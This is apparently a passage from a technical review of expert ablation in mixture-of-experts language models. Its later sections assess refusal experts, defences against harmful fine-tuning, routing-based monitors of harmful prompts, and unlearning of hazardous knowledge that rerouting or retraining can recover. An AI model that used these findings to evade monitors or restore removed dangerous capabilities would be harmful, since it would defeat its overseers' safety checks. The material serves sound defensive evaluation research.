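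Not all super experts are rarely used. Five of the ten in DeepSeek-R1 are shared experts, which run on every token. Su and colleagues report router scores but not utilisation rates. The evidence of low use in DeepSeek-V2-Lite is indirect. When Ali and colleagues deleted the less-used half of the experts in each layer, the deleted experts included one super expert, number 54 in layer 3. Average accuracy fell to 55.2%, compared with 60.6% when they kept that expert.

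This may partly explain why deleting the least-used experts damaged DeepSeek-V2-Lite so badly in Liu and colleagues' experiments. It can't fully explain such damage, because OLMoE was badly damaged too, and Ali and colleagues found no super experts in that model.

Measures of output size are more sensitive than counts to rare, large outputs. If an expert processes 128 tokens, with an output of length 744 on the first and length 1 on each of the others, the first token makes up less than 1% of its uses but raises its average output length from 1 to 6.8. Most of the criteria that Ali and colleagues compared take output size into account, and frequency was the only one that deleted expert 54.

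A huge output doesn't prove that an expert matters. Some experts in the last layers also produce extreme values, but removing three of them from Qwen3's last layer raised perplexity on encyclopedia text only from 8.70 to 8.71. Removing the super experts raised it to 59.86. Su and colleagues therefore call an expert "super" only if it meets three conditions: its largest output is in the model's top 0.5%, that output is more than a tenth of the model's maximum, and the expert is in a layer where the lasting enormous values form.

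Average loss can also understate the damage. Removing the super experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18, but the model then scored zero in a maths competition. Removing expert 54 from DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76 but lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

### Why did early layers seem so tolerant?

Qwen3's super experts are all in early layers, yet Engmann and colleagues found that OLMoE's early layers tolerate removing most of their active experts. The main difference is that Engmann and colleagues altered one position at a time and measured the loss only at that position. Su and colleagues removed experts at every position, including the first, and the missing attention sink then affected every later token.

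A test that samples 500 random positions from 2,048-token texts will include a first token only about one time in five. Even then, the loss at that position would measure only how well the model predicts the second token, not the damage to the rest of the text.

The results also depend on which models and layers are tested. Ali and colleagues looked for super experts in a later version of OLMoE and found only one weak candidate, whose removal had no detectable effect. DeepSeek-V2-Lite does have super experts, in layers 3 and 4, but Engmann and colleagues tested its layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26. Their results are therefore compatible with a few early experts being vital. A direct check would remove a super expert on the first token only, and then on all the other tokens only. If the sink explanation is right, removing it on the first token should cause nearly all the damage.

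### What takes the expert's place?

The result of an ablation also depends on what the layer computes instead. Suppose a router selects three experts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the next-best expert would get 0.1 on the same scale. There are at least five ways to remove the top expert. The last column shows the layer's output if every expert happens to output the number 10:

| Method | Weights | Total weight | Layer's output |
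|---|---|---|---|
| Set the expert's output to zero | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Rescale the remaining weights | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 10 |
| Admit the next-best expert | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Admit the next-best expert and rescale | 0.5, 0.33, 0.17 | 1 | 10 |
| Use the expert's average output | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1 | 10 |

Removing the same expert can halve the layer's output or leave it unchanged. Zeroing an expert removes the expert's contribution and also lowers the total weight, so the measured effect mixes the two.

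Ali and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. They removed the same half of the experts from a model each time and changed only what filled the gaps. Average accuracy on the nine multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 40.5%, was:

| Model | Rescales weights in training | Unpruned | Next-best experts, training scale | Next-best experts, other scale | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
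| OLMoE | no | 66.8% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | no | 67.2% | 61.2% | 56.5% | 59.8% |
| Moonlight | yes | 71.5% | 60.1% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Granite (a small IBM model) | yes | 61.8% | 46.7% | 44.7% | 45.3% |

All four models did best with substitute experts when the weights followed the same rule as in training. OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite never rescale the selected weights to add up to one, so rescaling them after a removal inflates the remaining experts' outputs. Someone who overlooked this would conclude that average outputs replace missing experts better than substitute experts do. When the weights followed the training rule, substitute experts did better than average outputs in three models and about equally well in Moonlight.

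It also matters whether another expert replaces the removed one. If the slot stays empty, rescaling the remaining router weights to add up to one may be wrong, even for a model trained with rescaling, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes fine-tuning this model with some slots left empty. Accuracy was lower with rescaling than without it, probably because rescaling made the remaining experts' outputs too large.

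The result also depends on whether the removed expert's output is replaced with zero or with its average. Suppose an expert outputs 9, 10 and 11 on three tokens. Zeroing changes the output by about 10 each time, while substituting the average, 10, changes it by at most 1. If later layers depend on a steady value of about 10, zeroing can make the expert look vital even though its output carries little information about any particular token. Substituting the average measures that information better.

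However, an average is a poor replacement for a super expert's output. If the imaginary expert with 128 uses writes 744 to one entry on the first token and nearly zero on the other 127 tokens, its average for that entry is 5.8. That is far too small to create a sink on the first token, and it adds a spurious 5.8 on the others.

### Experts that cover for each other

Suppose experts A and B are duplicates, and either can do the job alone. The loss is 1 nat with both present, still 1 without A or without B, and 3 without both. Removing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. If L(S) is the loss after removing the set S, their interaction is

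$$L(\{A,B\}) - L(\{A\}) - L(\{B\}) + L(\varnothing) = 3 - 1 - 1 + 1 = 2.$$

A positive interaction means that removing A and B together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Zero means that the two amounts of damage add. The interaction is negative if A and B are both necessary for the same job, because removing the second does little further harm once the first is gone. For instance, if the loss rises from 1 to 3 whether A, B or both are removed, the interaction is 2 − (2 + 2) = −2.

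Close copies of experts seem to be rare, at least in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight. For each expert removed from these models, Ali and colleagues looked for a remaining expert in the same layer whose output, with each entry scaled and shifted, could predict the removed expert's output. With half the experts removed, they found an adequate match for at most 3 of the 832 removed experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and for none in Moonlight. When they planted 24 copies as a test, the method found all of them. It would miss a pair of duplicates if both were removed, or an expert whose work several others share.

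Later layers can also compensate for a missing expert. For example, if researchers remove an expert in layer 5 that marks a noun as plural, layer 9 might infer the plural from the verb. The final prediction would then hardly change, even though the model normally uses the expert. To detect this, researchers can remove the expert while holding all later layers' updates at their original values. If this does more damage than an ordinary removal, later layers were compensating during the ordinary removal.

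Nothing after the last layer can compensate in this way, which may be one reason why removing experts from OLMoE's last layer did the most harm. But Engmann and colleagues also found that removing one expert from the last layer changed the residual stream about 41 times as much as removing one from the first layer. This larger change could explain the greater harm even if later layers don't compensate for experts removed from earlier ones.

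### Damage from unfamiliar inputs

Removing an expert can do damage simply because later layers were trained with its output present, as with DeepSeekMoE's shared expert. The comparison of weight scales shows how much an unfamiliar input can matter. Both versions of DeepSeek-V2-Lite lacked the same experts and used the same rule to choose substitutes, but the version with an unfamiliar weight scale lost 4.7 points more.

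Without its super experts, a model's later attention sublayers receive a first token unlike almost any they received in training, so removing these experts doesn't show that mathematical reasoning requires an attention sink. Su and colleagues cite work by the Qwen team in which adding a gate after attention eliminated the extreme values and sinks and improved performance. With a gate, a head can shrink its output directly instead of putting unused weight on the first token. Super experts therefore seem to be needed because of one attention design, and a model with a different design can work without them.

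### Controls for a sound test

Random experts used for comparison should match the removed experts in both layer and use. The same-layer controls for Qwen3 show that removing three arbitrary experts from those layers is harmless. But a random expert would seldom process the first token, and the random control in Ternovtsii and Bilak's test has the same weakness. A closer match would be one of the other seven experts that the router selects for that token.

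The mismatch is worse for DeepSeek-R1. Five of the ten removed experts run on every token, while an average routed expert runs on about 3%. The random controls almost certainly consisted mainly of routed experts, so they can't show how much of the collapse came from losing any five shared experts.

If removing one expert has no effect, researchers should try removing it together with others before calling it dispensable. They can't test every combination, since 6,144 experts form almost 19 million pairs. They can start with experts that have similar outputs or that the router often selects together, and compare the effect of removing them with that of removing other groups of the same size.

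The test should also include tasks that the expert is not supposed to serve, with scores corrected for guessing and for bias toward particular answers. After Ali and colleagues removed half of Moonlight's experts, the model answered "A" to 93% of MMLU questions. In a version that replaced each removed expert with a simple function of its input, correcting for the model's bias toward certain letters raised its score from 28.7% to 37.7%. The uncorrected score overstated how much knowledge the model had lost.

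Multiple-choice tests can miss damage too, so researchers should also test text the model generates. With a quarter of the experts replaced by their average outputs, OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight kept 92–97% of their multiple-choice accuracy but only 5–65% of their GSM8K scores. Moonlight's multiple-choice accuracy was 68.7% with either average outputs or substitute experts, but its GSM8K score was 32.6% with average outputs and 42.8% with substitute experts. None of the programs Moonlight wrote with average outputs was valid Python. With substitute experts, its programs followed Python's syntax but called functions that don't exist.

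Finally, testing many experts requires a corrected significance threshold, as in the audit by Engmann and colleagues. Holm's method is a less strict alternative to the Bonferroni correction. It orders the m p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Ali and colleagues applied it to 111 comparisons, and 47 passed.

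This doesn't correct for luck in the text used to choose the experts. In OLMoE, one way of choosing which half of the experts to remove beat another by 1.8 points with the first sample of text, but by only 0.5 points with each of two others. Repeating the whole procedure on fresh text would expose this kind of luck, and it takes little work compared with building a theory on a lucky sample.

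## Can routing patterns support claims about safety-relevant behaviour?

Suppose a model's router uses one expert on 30% of harmful prompts and only 10% of harmless ones. A developer might conclude that the expert responds to harmful topics, that it makes the model refuse, that its use can warn of a harmful request, or that deleting it would remove a dangerous capability. Any of these could be false even if both percentages are right, and each needs its own evidence:

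| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The expert responds to harmful topics | Routing on harmful and harmless prompts that are alike in other respects |
| The expert causes refusal | A change in refusals after altering the expert, compared with altering similar experts, while the model still answers harmless requests |
| The expert's use is a warning signal | Correct predictions on new prompts, at a realistic rate of harm |
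| Disabling the expert removes a capability | Failure on behavioural tests that persists after rewording, rerouting and further training |

### What else differs between harmful and harmless prompts

In a comparison of routing on harmful and harmless prompts, the harmful ones may be about drugs and malware, while the harmless ones are about recipes and holidays. An expert that processes chemical names would then look like a harm detector, even though the router would use it just as often on a pharmacology exam. Wording can mislead in the same way. If the harmful prompts are mostly commands and the harmless ones mostly questions, the comparison will pick out experts that process commands.

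Prompt length affects the results when researchers count an expert as used if the router selects it at least once in a prompt. An expert with a 1% chance of selection at each token, independently, will appear in 18% of 20-token prompts and 63% of 100-token prompts. Averaging over tokens avoids this problem, but the chat template, the fixed text and markers that software wraps around a user's message, can still distort the comparison. If only one set of prompts has a template, the comparison measures the template's effect on routing. A template in both sets can hide a real difference. For example, if each prompt has 40 template tokens and 10 from the user, and an expert processes every user token in one set and none in the other, its selection rate would differ by only 20 percentage points between the sets.

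Counting expert selections while the model writes its answer adds another confound. Refusals tend to repeat the same apologies, so the experts that stand out may simply be the ones that process apologetic wording.

A better design varies topic and response separately. Researchers could take harmless questions about medicines and gardening, and precede each with an instruction either to answer or to decline, in similar words and of equal length. They would then count experts only on the question's own tokens, which are the same under both instructions. Invented results for one expert might be:

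| Topic | Told to answer | Told to decline |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 29% | 30% |
| Gardening | 10% | 11% |

The routing rate changes by 19 points with the topic but by only one point with whether the model declines or answers. Someone who compared only declined medicine questions with answered gardening questions would find rates of 30% and 10%, and might mistake the effect of topic for evidence of a refusal expert.

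A model that declines because it was told to may behave differently from one that refuses a harmful request, so the design should also include pairs of requests on the same subject, in nearly the same words, where the model refuses one and answers the other. Harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake are especially useful because they separate the effect of refusing from the effect of a harmful request.

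*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in matched comparisons that routing followed the topic of a request much more than whether the model refused it. Experts could still play a role in refusal. The router could send a question to the same expert whether the model refuses or answers, and that expert could produce different outputs because its input also carries information about the rest of the prompt.

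### Do particular experts cause refusal?

*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that experts identified by their routing were poor guides to where a model represents refusal. Some research on making models safer gives more support to the idea that a limited set of experts matters.

In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for experts that the router selected more often when a model complied with a harmful request than when it refused a plainer version of the same request. They alternated between training only those experts to refuse and training the router to treat both versions alike. In OLMoE, the share of harmless responses rose to 98–100% on the kinds of prompt used in training.

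They then tried to undo the repair by restoring the selected experts' old weights, which lowered the share from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of random experts lowered it only to 92%. Copying the retrained experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%.

These effects are large, but the random control is weak. Only selected experts had been trained, so restoring the old weights of most other experts would change nothing. The test shows where the repair is, which may not be where the original model computed its refusals. A fairer control is to train random experts to refuse. Liang and colleagues report that this harmed general abilities and led to more refusals of harmless requests, so their choice of experts seems to matter, at least for side effects.

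It's less clear what the selection measures. The two versions of each request matched in intent but not in wording, so the selection may partly reflect wording. Between 86% and 96% of the selected experts were in OLMoE's first four layers, even though the average difference in routing was about the same in all 16 layers. Routing in the early layers varied more from batch to batch, and picking the largest differences in each batch favours the experts with the noisiest counts.

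Liang and colleagues also tested how much ordinary safety training depends on routing. They trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse, which raised the share of harmless responses from 10–47% to 99% or 100% on three kinds of test prompt. When they made this model use the original model's expert selections while reading the prompts, the share fell to 54–61%. With their own method, it stayed at 94–96%. Much of the safety gained by ordinary training thus depended on sending prompts to different experts, though some of it remained under the original routing.

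Fine-tuning a model for a new task can weaken its safety training, even if the new data is harmless. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, tried to prevent this by preserving the model's routing. They measured routing drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new routing probabilities at the last token of a harmful instruction. In three models, drift and harmful responses rose together during fine-tuning.

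That correlation is weak evidence, because anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with harmfulness. The intervention is more informative. Kim and colleagues added a penalty for drift on 100 harmful instructions and fine-tuned eight models on data that included harmful examples. The share of unsafe responses was:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the penalty |
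|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

The penalty had little effect on performance or training time. OLMoE scored 48.9 on the new task, summarising dialogues, with the penalty and 49.3 without it, and training took about 2% longer.

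These results are a good reason to monitor and preserve routing during fine-tuning, but they don't show that the experts on the preserved routes cause refusal. Training can keep the router's scores steady by keeping the hidden state steady, which would help preserve refusal wherever the model computes it. Researchers could check this by applying a similar penalty to the hidden states while leaving the routing free to change.

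The two defences also involve different parts of OLMoE. Kim and colleagues found that penalising drift in the upper half of the layers worked about as well as penalising it in all of them, whereas Liang and colleagues retrained experts almost entirely in the first four layers. Both may be good places to intervene, but it's hard to argue that either is the only location of refusal.

*Bag of Tricks for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning all the weights first and then freezing the router gave the best safety results of the schedules compared. This fits the idea that stable routing helps, although a frozen router can still select different experts as the hidden states change.

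### Experts for staying faithful to a source

Researchers have also looked for experts that help a model avoid one kind of hallucination, answers that the supplied text doesn't support. Bai, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that load balancing hides these experts from ordinary counts. They therefore retrained only the routers, using questions that came with a passage, and then counted how often the new routers selected each expert.

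One test, NQ-Swap, alters the facts in a passage so that the model has to answer from the passage instead of its memory. Retraining the routers raised exact-match accuracy from 28% to 76% in OLMoE and from 16% to 64% in Mixtral. The experts hadn't changed, so they could already support much better answers than the models gave with their original routers. Routers retrained on one set of questions also improved performance on other sets.

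Part of the gain probably came from learning the expected format, since exact-match scoring gives no credit for a right answer inside a longer sentence. On another test, SQuAD, the original OLMoE scored 27% for exact matches but 49% on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. After retraining, the two scores were much closer, at 81% and 88%.

To test the experts' role, Bai and colleagues masked the ones that the retrained router selected most often. This cut the exact-match score on NQ-Swap by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM-MoE. Masking the same number of experts that the original router selected most often did less damage. But the retrained model presumably depended more on the experts it now used most, so the comparison doesn't show whether the damage came from what those experts do or from how much the model used them. Testing the masked models on questions without a passage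 would show whether the damage was specific to answering from a passage.

Another result from Bai and colleagues casts doubt on the idea that load balancing hides the relevant experts. They compared fine-tuning the experts chosen by the retrained router with fine-tuning those chosen by an existing method that uses the original router. Averaged over five tests, exact-match scores were only 0.2 to 1.5 points higher with the retrained router, depending on the model, so the original router was nearly as good for deciding which experts to fine-tune.

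### Routing as a warning signal

A warning signal's usefulness depends on how often it is right, not on whether it causes what it predicts. If the router reliably used a chemical-names expert on dangerous requests and rarely on others, a monitor could use that pattern even if the expert had nothing to do with danger or refusal.

For the expert at the start of this section, suppose that 1% of prompts are harmful. Out of 10,000 prompts, 100 are harmful and the router uses the expert on 30 of them. It also uses the expert on 990 of the 9,900 harmless prompts. The probability that a prompt is harmful, given that the router used the expert, is

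$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.01}{0.3 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} = \frac{30}{1020} \approx 2.9\%.$$

When a prompt uses the expert, the probability that it is harmful nearly triples, but 97% of the alarms are false, and the monitor misses 70 of the 100 harmful prompts. The monitor might still help to choose prompts for a more intensive check, but an alarm would be a very poor reason to block a user.

For half of the alarms to be right, the router would have to use the expert on only 0.3% of harmless prompts. If three such experts were independent, a prompt that used all three would have a 21% probability of being harmful, but only 2.7% of harmful prompts would use all three. But experts in different layers are unlikely to be independent, because their routers read the same residual stream at different stages.

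Unusually low router confidence might indicate unfamiliar input. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts and found that the router's highest probability was lower than on the original texts. They attribute this to hidden states that align less well with the router's matrix. The result is promising for a monitor, but scrambled text is easy to recognise. The model's loss would presumably rise on it too, so router confidence would have to add information beyond that simpler signal. Router confidence may also fail to separate harmful from harmless input, since it could be high for a harmful request in ordinary English and low for a harmless poem in dialect.

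A serious test of the monitor would use new prompts, including some on topics absent from the data used to build it and some worded to avoid detection. Developers would have to repeat the test after every fine-tuning run, because Kim and colleagues found that routing on harmful prompts drifts even when the new training data is harmless.

### Does disabling an expert remove a capability?

Routing counts can't show why a model fails a test of dangerous knowledge after someone disables an expert. The model may have lost the knowledge or the ability to answer in the required format, or it may be routing the questions to experts that can't answer them. The knowledge might even remain in a form that a little training would bring back.

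A behavioural test should ask for the same knowledge in several ways, include written answers, and check harmless questions from the same field. It should also try to teach the model the capability again. If the model recovers its old score with much less training than a similar model that never had the knowledge needs to reach that score, some of the knowledge was probably still there.

Research on unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, shows why these checks matter. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that as unlearning went on, routers gradually stopped selecting the experts they had originally used for the material, even when the router's weights were frozen. The loss suggested successful forgetting, but the paper calls this "fake unlearning" because the experts that held the knowledge could be left out of the training.

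Their remedy is to train a single expert, the one with the highest average routing weight on the material, while a penalty keeps the router selecting it. For one unlearning method, they compared this with training a random expert. The table gives accuracy on the material that the model was supposed to forget:

| Model | Material | Before | Selected expert trained | Random expert trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
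| Qwen1.5-MoE | hazardous knowledge | 41.9% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | hazardous knowledge | 38.0% | 28.6% | 27.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | real-world facts | 42.4% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | real-world facts | 53.8% | 1.3% | 11.8% |

The hazardous-knowledge test, WMDP, is multiple-choice, and guessing scores about 25%. Training the selected expert led to more forgetting in three of the four comparisons, so routing helped find a good place to intervene. This doesn't show that the expert contained the knowledge. The unlearning method pushes the model's hidden states in a random direction when the model processes the unwanted material, and an expert that handles many of the relevant tokens is a convenient place to do that, even if the knowledge is stored elsewhere.

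In *GRIP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested for hidden knowledge more directly by running the model after unlearning with the expert selections that the original router would have made. With ordinary unlearning, accuracy on hazardous questions about cybersecurity rose from 26% to 37%, so some of the knowledge was still in the model. With the single-expert method, it rose from 25% to 33%. Their own method restricts changes to the router so that it keeps its old selections on text the model should remember, which means more of the forgetting has to happen in the experts. With that method, accuracy rose only from 24% to 27%.

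Zhu and colleagues describe these increases as the share of forgotten questions that the model recovered, but the figures match the rise in accuracy over all questions. The share of forgotten questions recovered would be larger. A higher score under the old routing proves that knowledge survived, but an unchanged score doesn't rule out that further training could restore it.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, went further and built experts meant for removal. They found the experts that the router selected more often on hazardous text than on general text, and added copies of them to the model. They then trained the new experts only on hazardous text, the old experts only on general text, and the router on both. After training, they deleted the new experts and used a light unlearning step to clean up what remained.

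In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on MMLU by less than 3. Jin and colleagues then measured how much came back during fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary data:

| Method | After removal | After fine-tuning | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the older unlearning methods | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |
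| Removable experts | 32.4% | 42.8% | 20% |

The last column uses the original model's accuracy of 83.2%. Before fine-tuning, both methods seemed to have removed a lot of knowledge. Only the relearning test showed that most of it could still be recovered easily after ordinary unlearning.

This is the best evidence here that deleting experts can remove a capability, but routing counts were used only to choose which experts to copy. Deliberate training then concentrated the knowledge in the copies. Some of it still remained elsewhere in the model, so the clean-up step was necessary. Deleting the existing experts that the router selects most often for hazardous text would probably leave much more of the knowledge behind.

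The relearning result also needs qualifying, because in the procedure that Jin and colleagues describe, the developer reattaches the removable experts before fine-tuning and deletes them afterwards. The experts can then absorb hazardous knowledge that the model relearns during fine-tuning. This suits a developer who releases the public version after these steps. Someone who downloads that version would fine-tune it without those experts, and might use text on the removed subject instead of ordinary data. A claim that the capability is gone from the public version should rest on a test under those conditions.
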